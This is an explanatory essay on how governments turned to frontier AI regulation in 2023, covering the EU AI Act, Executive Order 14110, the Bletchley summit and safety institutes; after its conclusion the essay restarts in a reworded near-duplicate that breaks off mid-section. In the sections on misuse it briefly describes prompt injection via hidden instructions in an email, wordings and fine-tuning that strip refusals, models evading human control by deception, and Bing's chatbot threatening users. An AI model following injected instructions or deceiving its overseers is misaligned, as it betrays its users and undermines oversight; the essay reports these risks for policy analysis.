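# How governments responded to frontier AI, and why the rules are hard to enforce

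## How governments turned to frontier AI in 2023

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems companies build on them. Examples include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Until 2023, almost no government had rules or specialist staff for such models. Laws on privacy, discrimination and consumer protection covered AI as they covered other software, and the AI bills then before parliaments mostly dealt with particular uses, such as hiring or policing. By the end of that year, the US president had ordered developers of the largest models to report on their work, Britain had hosted an international summit and opened a testing institute, and European Union negotiators had agreed on binding rules for general-purpose models. Some of these measures have lasted, but the next US president revoked the American order.

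### What a frontier model is

A model of this kind is a file of numbers, called weights, that set how strongly the units in a neural network act on one another. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, while an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The total number of arithmetic operations used in training is called the training compute and is counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Regulators are interested in training compute because it is one of the few facts about a model that anyone can estimate before the model exists. It also explains why so few developers build frontier models, since building a leading system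 from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

A newly pre-trained model has broad knowledge, but it only predicts text. Developers fine-tune it to make an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller, selected set of examples, or rewarding the outputs people prefer and penalising the rest. It costs little compared with pre-training, and anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model again to remove the refusals. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, while others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access.

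Laws also have to distinguish models from systems. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content filters. An agent is a system whose model can plan and use software tools, such as a browser or a memory store, to carry out a multi-step task with little human direction. Often one company trains a model and another builds a product on it, so a duty on "the provider" can fall on either company.

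An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Nearly every rule on frontier AI relies on evaluations at some point. However, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be after release.

### The record before 2023

In 2021 the European Union had the most ambitious AI bill in the world, but it did not address general-purpose models. The European Commission's draft AI Act, published that April, sorted AI by what people use it for. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set heavy testing and documentation requirements for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. It also required disclosures for some chatbots and deepfakes, and left nearly everything else alone. A model that can write a poem, debug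 code and answer questions about virology has no single intended use. Under the draft, its developer had no duties until someone built the model into a high-risk product, and those duties then fell largely on whoever built the product. Such models already existed when the Commission published the draft, as OpenAI had announced its language model GPT-3 eleven months earlier.

American policy consisted mostly of voluntary guidance. The White House issued a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) followed in January 2023 with a framework for managing AI risk. The export controls of October 2022 were binding, but they restricted sales of advanced chips to China and did not regulate model training in the United States. In March 2023, a British government white paper proposed that existing regulators apply general principles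 within their own sectors, without a new statute.

Lawmakers were already paying some attention to AI before 2023. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, found that in the records of 127 countries, the number of bills containing the phrase "artificial intelligence" that became law rose from one in 2016 to 37 in 2022. This count is a poor measure of frontier AI regulation because it includes any statute with the phrase, whether it funds a research programme or restricts a product. A developer in 2022 could have complied with all 37 laws and still trained and released the most capable model in the world without telling any government.

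### From ChatGPT to the first official responses

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Its underlying model improved on ones that researchers had used for two years, but now the public, including ministers and journalists, could try it. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, which was much more capable.

Eight days after GPT-4 appeared, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter. It called on all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. The signatories included Elon Musk and two of the best-known researchers in the field, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No laboratory paused and no government imposed a moratorium, but the letter made the subject respectable. At the beginning of May Geoffrey Hinton,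 whose work on neural networks underlies the technology, left Google, saying he wanted to speak freely about its dangers. On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that his industry needed regulation, and suggested licences for the most powerful models. Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Hinton and Bengio.

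The warnings had no legal force, and their direct effect on what followed is easy to overstate, because some official moves were already under way. Italy's data protection authority had blocked ChatGPT at the end of March under ordinary privacy law, and lifted the block a month later after OpenAI made changes. The British government announced a £100 million taskforce on foundation models in April, before Hinton resigned. But what governments did from May onwards is hard to explain without the warnings. The G7 leaders, meeting in Hiroshima that month, started a joint process on generative AI. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, met the heads of the three leading laboratories in Downing Street, and in June announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. Frontier risks had been a minor theme in the white paper his government published ten weeks earlier.

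In July the White House announced that seven companies had made voluntary commitments on testing and security. In October the G7 issued guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers, which were also voluntary. China moved faster towards binding rules than any Western government. Its interim measures on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, made companies offering such services to the public responsible for their content and, in many cases, required them to pass a security assessment. The measures mainly targeted what chatbots would say to Chinese users and did not cover research or internal use.

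Legislators' attention to AI rose sharply in 2023. The number of witnesses at AI hearings in the US Congress went from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Members of Congress proposed 181 AI bills in 2023, up from 88 the year before, and mentions of AI in legislatures around the world rose from 1,247 to 2,175, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*. The absolute numbers need some care, because a later edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), gives 1,557 mentions for 2023 across 75 countries. *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, by the American consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen, counts more than 3,400 people who lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023, 120 percent more than in 2022.

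### The case for regulating the model

In mid-2023, all these officials lacked an account of why a general-purpose model should need its own rules, separate from rules on its uses. The British white paper held that the risks of AI "depend principally on the context of its application", and the EU's draft rested on the same idea. That summer, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the fullest argument against this idea. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and critics would later point to the company ties.

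They defined a frontier model more narrowly than everyday usage does, as a highly capable general model that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale. Their examples include helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, and evading human control by deception. They conceded that the models then on the market did not yet appear to have such capabilities. But they wanted rules to apply before anyone knew whether a model had them because, they argued, three features of the technology make it unsafe to wait and see.

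First, capabilities arrive unexpectedly. A model's average error falls smoothly as developers add data and compute, but its skill at a particular task can jump. Anderljung and colleagues cite modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, while noting that other researchers dispute whether these jumps are real or a product of how people measure them. Even without jumps, developers can miss capabilities, because nobody can test a general model on every task it might perform and users keep finding new ones. People discovered after release that telling a model to reason step by step considerably improved its answers. Giving the same model a search engine or a calculator also changes what it can do. Because of such changes, a safety test done on the day of release soon becomes out of date.

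Misuse of a released model is also hard to prevent. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get around the refusals. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a text the model will read, such as an email, so that the model follows the attacker instead of the user. Harm also often depends on context the model cannot see, which no patch will change. For example, the same persuasive paragraph can serve a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

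AI capabilities also spread beyond the companies that first develop them. Training a frontier model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost very little, so many more people could misuse a dangerous model than could build one. Meta gave researchers controlled access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them publicly. DeepMind had a model better than GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Thieves can also steal a model's weights before its developer releases it. Anderljung and colleagues point out that these difficulties compound, because a developer may discover what a model can do only after copies are beyond its control.

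If they are right, rules on uses will miss much of the danger. A hospital or a bank is easy to find and regulate, but a criminal group with a downloaded model is neither. So the paper asks for intervention during development and at release as well as in use, and proposes three building blocks:

- Standards for safe development and release, which experts from industry, academia and civil society would write and which could later become law.
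- Visibility for regulators, through compulsory disclosure, audits and protection for whistleblowers.
- Ways to secure compliance, starting with self-certification and going on, if the risks warrant it, to a supervisory authority with powers to fine, or to licences.

The proposed standards are modest. Developers would assess the risks before release, let outsiders check the assessment, use the results to decide whether and how to release, and reassess when new information comes in.

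The paper is more cautious than its reputation suggests. It says that requiring licences for the models of 2023 could well be too burdensome, that its own definition is too imprecise for a statute, and that premature rules might write bad practices into law while the technology is still young. It also warns that regulators with too little expertise would be open to capture by the companies they oversee, and that even competent regulation could strengthen incumbents. The first two building blocks carry much less of this risk than the third, and governments took them up first.

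### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023. Most of the order gave instructions to federal agencies, under eight principles that ranged from safety to workers' rights and the government's own hiring. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for safe development and for red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. The Department of Energy had to build tools for testing whether models could assist with nuclear, biological or chemical threats. Section 4.2, however, applied to private companies.

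It applied to what the order called a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a large general model that performs, or could easily be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order gives three examples: lowering the barrier for non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; powerful offensive hacking; and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The July paper lists nearly the same three, plus personalised disinformation, and its wording for the third is almost identical: "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". Section 4.2 evidently drew on the same ideas. A model meets the order's definition even if its developer has added safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous capability.

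The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to start requiring information from any company developing such a model or showing an intention to. Each company had to report its current and planned training runs and how it protected them from sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, how the weights were protected, and how the model had performed in red-team tests. Until NIST's guidance was ready, the reports had to include any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Owners of very large computing clusters had to declare their location and capacity. The model-reporting duties applied provisionally to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which probably no existing model had reached. The threshold was lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.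 The department also had to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers training large models.

Section 4.2 required companies to report test results but did not require them to run any tests. A developer that had never checked whether its model could help with a biological weapon had no results to report on that risk. The government also could not use the section to delay a release or require a fix. In the July paper's terms, the section provided visibility and some preparatory work on standards, but left compliance with those standards to the companies.

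The limits follow partly from the legal basis. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which among other things lets the government demand information from industries that matter to national defence. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University, pointed to the contrast between this Cold War statute and the broad social concerns behind the order, which included algorithmic discrimination and job losses. The objection has some force against the order as a whole but less against section 4.2, which covered weapons, hacking and the security of weights. The Commerce Department had also long sent surveys to defence suppliers under similar powers. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, ran a pilot survey of AI developers in 2024 and that September proposed to make the reporting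 permanent (*Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*, 2024). The law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* notes that companies would have had to report every quarter, and that the proposal rested mainly on Order 14110 and the 1950 Act.

One of those two supports disappeared on 20 January 2025, when Donald Trump revoked Order 14110 on the first day of his second term. The revoking order also cancelled a long list of Biden's other measures. *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), from the law firm Wiley, noted that Trump had signalled the move for months. The revocation immediately halted the safety and transparency requirements for developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025).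 Three days later Trump signed a second order, which told agencies to revise or rescind any actions taken under Biden's order that were inconsistent with enhancing American leadership in AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) justified this by saying that Biden had imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control" that would stifle innovation and threaten American leadership.

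That seems exaggerated as a description of section 4.2. Answering questions every quarter is not much of a burden for a handful of the richest companies in the world. A fairer complaint would be that the order was a first step towards heavier regulation, taken without Congress. Bypassing Congress also weakened the order, because a later president could cancel it with a signature, and the first American reporting duties for frontier developers lasted less than fifteen months. Trump's Order 14409, issued in 2026, included some tasks similar to those in 14110 but made oversight of the models voluntary, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains.

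### Bletchley, the safety institutes and the deal in Brussels

The British summit opened at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, two days after Biden signed. Its main product was *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed. Notably, both the United States and China were among them. The signatories agreed that the most capable models carry "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not, and were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. Their reason, which echoes the July paper, was that people do not fully understand what these models can do and so find it hard to predict.

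The declaration was not binding. In it, governments "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" developers to be transparent about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. Developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but no clause makes this a duty. The joint agenda has two items: governments would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and each would develop its own policies, which the declaration explicitly acknowledges might differ. A binding agreement with the same signatories was not achievable in 2023, but the summit did lead to further work, including the international scientific report that Bengio chairs, whose second edition appeared in February 2026.

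Governments also created a new type of public body. In November 2023, Britain turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced an institute of the same name within the Commerce Department. These were the first two, and Stanford HAI lists others that governments pledged in May 2024. The institutes were meant to give governments staff who could test advanced models themselves and judge what developers told them. Neither the British nor the American institute began with a legal right to see unreleased models, so both needed the developers' consent.

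Accounts differ on where the American institute came from. Bloomberg Government says Biden's order prompted its creation. The Conference Board, a business research group, said in *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order* in January 2025 that the institute was created separately, with its own legal foundation, and that its future was unclear. The institute outlived the order, which supports the second account, at least on the law. The Trump administration kept it and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Britain had by then renamed its own the AI Security Institute (AISI). Both changes moved the emphasis from safety in general to national security.

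The European Union was the only Western government to finish 2023 with an agreement on binding law for these models. In June the European Parliament had voted to add duties for foundation models to the Commission's use-based draft. In November France, Germany and Italy resisted these duties and argued for codes of conduct instead, partly out of concern for European start-ups. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after three days of talks. It kept the draft's use-based structure and added rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Nearly all of these models are subject to documentation duties. The most capable, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", are subject to heavier duties, including evaluation and incident reporting. The political deal did not itself bind companies. The Act became law in 2024, and the duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025 (Stanford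 HAI), almost three years after ChatGPT's release.

### Were governments late?

People who call the government response belated can point to much evidence that was public well before 2023. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for most of 2019 because it feared misuse. In February 2019, Nvidia released a model that generates realistic faces, and by the end of the year fake social media accounts were using such faces. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that one model could do many tasks it hadn't been specifically trained for. Several of the problems that Anderljung and colleagues describe were visible in these cases. At trivial cost, a government could have hired a few dozen people to track where the technology was going, but none had more than some small units doing this.

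The defence of acting slowly is that early rules would have fitted the wrong technology, and the EU's own draft supports it. Had Brussels passed the 2021 text quickly, Europe would have had a comprehensive AI law that didn't cover the most capable models. The slow procedure gave the Parliament time to add them. Rules written in 2023 have also become dated. The American order and the European Act both used training compute to identify dangerous models, but Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from techniques applied after the initial training and from letting a model compute for longer when it answers.

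Other critics distrusted the alarm of 2023 itself. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that October that large companies were promoting fears of extinction to obtain rules that would hurt smaller and open competitors. Meta had its own interest here, since it published its models' weights. Others objected that talk of extinction drew attention from harms AI was already doing, such as discrimination. The suspicion about the companies' motives is reasonable on its face. Compliance costs do weigh more on small firms, as the July paper admits, and several of its authors worked for companies that licences would have protected.

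But the companies' behaviour does not fit the theory neatly. Although OpenAI's chief executive asked senators for regulation, the company had also lobbied EU officials not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk, *Time* reported in June 2023. The lobbying figures are inconclusive. Technology firms supplied about 20 percent of the AI lobbyists that Public Citizen counted in 2023, more than any other industry, but a headcount does not show what the lobbyists asked for. Industry's share of witnesses at congressional AI hearings was 27 percent in the 2023–24 session, slightly less than in the previous one, according to Stanford HAI. It rose to 37 percent afterwards, when federal policy was turning towards deregulation.

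Another argument is that industry gains more from delay than from alarm. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) criticise the demand that regulators wait for firm evidence of harm. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, had for example called for policy based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed a safety bill in 2024. The investor Martin Casado wanted no new rules until researchers understood how much risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that estimates of catastrophic risk are meaningless without past data to calibrate them. Casper and colleagues reply that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used the same language for decades to delay regulation. They ask readers to match three unattributed quotations on the need for more research to their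 sources: testimony on smoking from 1965, a 1990 paper against climate action and a 2024 letter by members of Congress about the Californian bill.

The comparison with the tobacco industry is effective rhetoric, but the parallel is loose. By 1965 the evidence that smoking causes cancer was strong and the industry was denying it. In 2023 even the advocates of frontier regulation accepted that the models on sale did not seem to have the capabilities they feared, so words that were evasive about smoking could be accurate about AI. The paper is stronger on why evidence is scarce. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in February 2023, the company patched it and never published an account of what had gone wrong, which left outside researchers unable to study the failure. If companies control the evidence and regulators may not act without it, a rule that requires waiting for evidence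 can delay regulation indefinitely.

Bengio and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects comes slowly. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, and one that waits for proof may leave people exposed. An earlier edition of their report, quoted at length in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), warned that if capabilities advance suddenly, waiting could make it impossible to reduce the risk at all. The California report, which Newsom commissioned after his veto, concludes from the dilemma that policy and evidence need not come in a fixed order, since well-designed policy can help produce evidence faster.

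How bad the dilemma is depends on whether dangerous capabilities come with warning, which is still an open question. Researchers at Google DeepMind, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), think they mostly do. They accept that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, but also that waiting for conclusive proof is not viable where the harm would be severe. They would postpone work on some risks, reasoning that capability does not usually jump when the inputs to training grow steadily, so people should see most dangers coming. This approach is conditional on safety research speeding up along with everything else. Anderljung and colleagues were less confident that there would be warning, because they thought a particular skill might appear suddenly or go unnoticed in a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

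Someone has to monitor frontier AI. I think "belated" accurately describes only some of what governments failed to do before 2023.

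## How governments turned to frontier AI in 2023

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems companies build on them, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Until 2023, almost no government had rules or specialist staff for such models. Laws on privacy, discrimination and consumer protection covered AI as they covered other software, and the AI bills then before parliaments mostly dealt with particular uses, such as hiring or policing. By the end of 2023, the US president had ordered developers of the largest models to report on their work, Britain had hosted an international summit and opened a testing institute, and negotiators in Brussels had agreed on binding duties for general-purpose models across the European Union. Some of these measures have lasted, but the next US president revoked the American order.

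### What a frontier model is

A model of this kind is a file of numbers, called weights, that set how strongly the units in a neural network act on one another. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set the weights. They feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The total number of arithmetic operations used in training is the training compute, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). It interests regulators because it is one of the few facts about a model that anyone can estimate before the model exists. Few companies work at the frontier because building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of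 millions of dollars.

A newly pre-trained model only continues text, so it makes a poor assistant. Developers fine-tune it to follow instructions and decline some requests, either by training it further on a smaller, selected set of examples or by rewarding the outputs people prefer and penalising the rest. Fine-tuning costs much less than pre-training, and anyone who has the model's weights can fine-tune it again to stop refusing requests. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, while others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access.

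Law also has to distinguish models from systems. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content filters. An agent is a system whose model can plan and use software tools, such as a browser or a memory store, to carry out a multi-step task with little human direction. Often one company trains a model and another builds a product on it, so a duty on "the provider" can fall on either company.

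An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Nearly every rule on frontier AI relies on evaluations at some point, but they provide weaker evidence than the word suggests. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be afterwards.

### The record before 2023

The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 was the most ambitious AI bill in the world at the time, but it had no provisions for general-purpose models. The draft sorted AI by use. It banned a few practices outright, such as social scoring by public authorities. It put heavy testing and documentation duties on "high-risk" uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control, required some chatbots and deepfakes to carry a disclosure, and left nearly everything else alone. A model that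 can write a poem, debug code and answer questions about virology has no single intended use. Its developer had no duties under the draft until someone built the model into a high-risk product, and the duties then fell largely on whoever built the product. OpenAI had announced such a model, GPT-3, eleven months before the draft.

American AI policy was mostly voluntary guidance. The White House issued a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body for technical standards, followed in January 2023 with a framework for managing AI risk. The export controls of October 2022 were binding, but they restricted sales of advanced chips to China and imposed no duties on companies training models in the United States. The British government proposed in a March 2023 white paper that existing regulators apply general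 principles within their own sectors, with no new statute.

The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), examined legislation in 127 countries and found that the number of bills containing the phrase "artificial intelligence" that became law rose from one in 2016 to 37 in 2022. This count is a poor measure of how governments regulated frontier AI, because it treats a law that funds a research programme the same as one that restricts a product. In 2022, no AI-specific rule required an American or British developer to tell any government that it was training or releasing the most capable model in the world.

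### From ChatGPT to the first official responses

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Its underlying technology improved on models that researchers had used for two years, but now the public, including ministers and journalists, could try it. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, which was much more capable.

Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. Elon Musk signed, as did Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in the field. No laboratory paused and no government imposed a moratorium. The letter's main effect was probably to make the subject respectable. At the beginning of May Geoffrey Hinton,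 whose work on neural networks underlies much of the technology, said he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that his industry needed regulation, and suggested licences for the most powerful models. Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Hinton and Bengio.

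The warnings had no legal force, and their direct effect on what came next is easy to overstate. Some governments were already acting. Italy's data protection authority had blocked ChatGPT at the end of March under ordinary privacy law, and lifted the block a month later after OpenAI made changes. The British government announced a £100 million taskforce on foundation models in April. But what governments did from May onwards is hard to explain without the warnings. That month, the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima and started a joint process on generative AI. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, met the heads of the three leading laboratories in Downing Street, and in June announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. Ten weeks before that announcement, his government had published a white paper in which frontier risks were a minor theme.

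In July the White House announced that seven companies had made voluntary commitments on testing and security. In October the G7 issued voluntary guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers. China moved faster towards binding rules than any Western government. Its interim measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They made companies offering such services to the public responsible for the content generated and, in many cases, required them to pass a security assessment. The measures dealt mainly with what chatbots would tell Chinese users and did not cover research or internal use.

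Political attention to AI rose abruptly in 2023. The number of witnesses at AI hearings in the US Congress went from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* reports that members of Congress proposed 181 AI bills in 2023, up from 88 the year before, and that mentions of AI in legislatures around the world rose from 1,247 to 2,175. The absolute numbers need some care, since a later edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), gives 1,557 mentions for 2023 across 75 countries. *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, by the American consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen, counted more than 3,400 people lobbying the federal government on AI in 2023, 120 percent more than in 2022.

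### The case for regulating the model

In mid-2023, officials lacked an account of why a general-purpose model should need rules separate from those on its uses. The British white paper stated that the risks of AI "depend principally on the context of its application", and the EU's draft was based on the same idea. That summer, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the fullest argument against this idea. Its 24 authors came from universities and think tanks, and from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

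"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" defines a frontier model more narrowly than everyday usage does, as a highly capable general model that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale. Its examples include helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, and evading human control by deception. The paper acknowledges that the models then on the market did not yet appear to have such capabilities. It argues that rules should apply before anyone knows whether a model has them, because three features of the technology make it unsafe to wait.

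Frontier models gain capabilities unexpectedly. A model's average error falls smoothly as developers add data and compute, but its skill at a particular task can jump. Anderljung and colleagues cite modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, while noting that other researchers dispute the finding. Even without such jumps, capabilities would be hard to foresee, because nobody can test a general model on every task it might perform, and users keep finding new ones. People discovered only after release that telling a model to reason step by step improved its answers considerably. Giving a model a search engine or a calculator also changes what it can do. A safety test on the day of release therefore can't cover everything the model will later be able to do.

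Misuse of a released model is also hard to prevent. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get around the refusals. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as an email, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its user. No patch will change the more basic problem that harm often depends on context the developer cannot see, such as whether a persuasive paragraph is for a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

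Models can also spread beyond their developers' control. Training one cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running it cost far less, so many more people could misuse a dangerous model than could build one. Meta gave researchers controlled access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them publicly. Thieves can also take a model's weights before its developer releases it. Competitors can build similar models, and DeepMind had one better than GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Anderljung and colleagues point out that the difficulties compound, because a developer may discover what a model can do only after losing control of the copies.

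If they are right, rules on uses will miss much of the danger. A hospital or a bank is easy to find and regulate, but a criminal group with a downloaded model is neither. So the paper's authors want intervention during development and at release as well as in use, and propose three building blocks:

- Standards for safe development and release, which experts from industry, academia and civil society would write and which could later become law.
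- Visibility for regulators, through disclosure, audits and protection for whistleblowers.
- Ways to secure compliance, starting with self-certification and going on, if the risks warrant it, to a supervisory authority with powers to fine, or to licences.

The proposed standards are modest. Developers would assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders check the assessment, use the results to decide whether and how to release the model, and reassess the risks when new information comes in.

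"Frontier AI Regulation" was cautious about its own proposals. It said that licensing the models of 2023 could well be an excessive burden, that its definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for a statute, and that premature rules might become rigid. It also warned that regulators with too little expertise would be open to capture by the companies they oversee, and that even competent regulation could strengthen incumbents. The first two building blocks, safety standards and reporting requirements, carry much less of this risk than the third, enforcement, and Washington took them up first.

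### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023. Most of it instructs federal agencies, under eight principles that range from safety to workers' rights and the government's own use of AI. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for safe development and for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. The Department of Energy had to build tools for testing whether models could assist with nuclear, biological or chemical threats. Unlike most of the order, Section 4.2 applied to private companies.

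It applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general models that perform, or could easily be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The order's three examples are lowering the barrier for non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, powerful offensive hacking, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The July paper has nearly the same list, including "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". Only its other example, personalised disinformation, is missing from the order's definition. Whoever drafted section 4.2 was evidently drawing on the same ideas. The definition also closes an obvious loophole by including models whose developers have added safeguards to keep users from the dangerous capability.

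The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to start requiring information from any company developing such a model or showing an intention to. Each company had to report its current and planned training runs and how it protected them from sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, how they guarded them, and how the model had performed in red-team tests. Until NIST's guidance was ready, these reports had to include any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and capacity. As an interim measure, the duties applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, a level that probably no existing model had reached, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.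 The department also had to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers training large models.

Section 4.2 required companies to report test results but did not require them to run any tests. A developer that had never checked whether its model could help with a biological weapon therefore had nothing to report on that risk. The government also could not use the section to delay a release or require a fix. In the July paper's terms, the section provided visibility and some preparatory work on standards, but left compliance with those standards to the companies.

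The limits of Biden's order follow partly from its legal basis. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which among other things lets the government demand information from industries that matter to national defence. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University, contrasted this Cold War statute with the order's broad social concerns, including algorithmic discrimination and job losses. The contrast matters for the order as a whole, but less for section 4.2, which concerned weapons, hacking and the security of model weights. The Commerce Department also had a long history of surveying defence suppliers. Its export-control arm, the Bureau of Industry and Security, ran a pilot survey in 2024 and that September proposed a standing rule. According to the bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements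 for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the rule would have covered the world's leading AI developers and cloud providers. They would have had to report every quarter, and the proposal rested mainly on Order 14110 and the 1950 Act, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

Donald Trump removed one of those two supports on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, when he revoked Order 14110 along with many of Biden's other measures. The law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025) noted that he had signalled the move for months. The revocation immediately halted the safety and transparency requirements for developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). Three days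 later Trump signed a second order, which told agencies to revise or rescind any actions taken under Biden's order that stood in the way of American leadership in AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) justified this on the grounds that Biden had imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control" on the development of AI.

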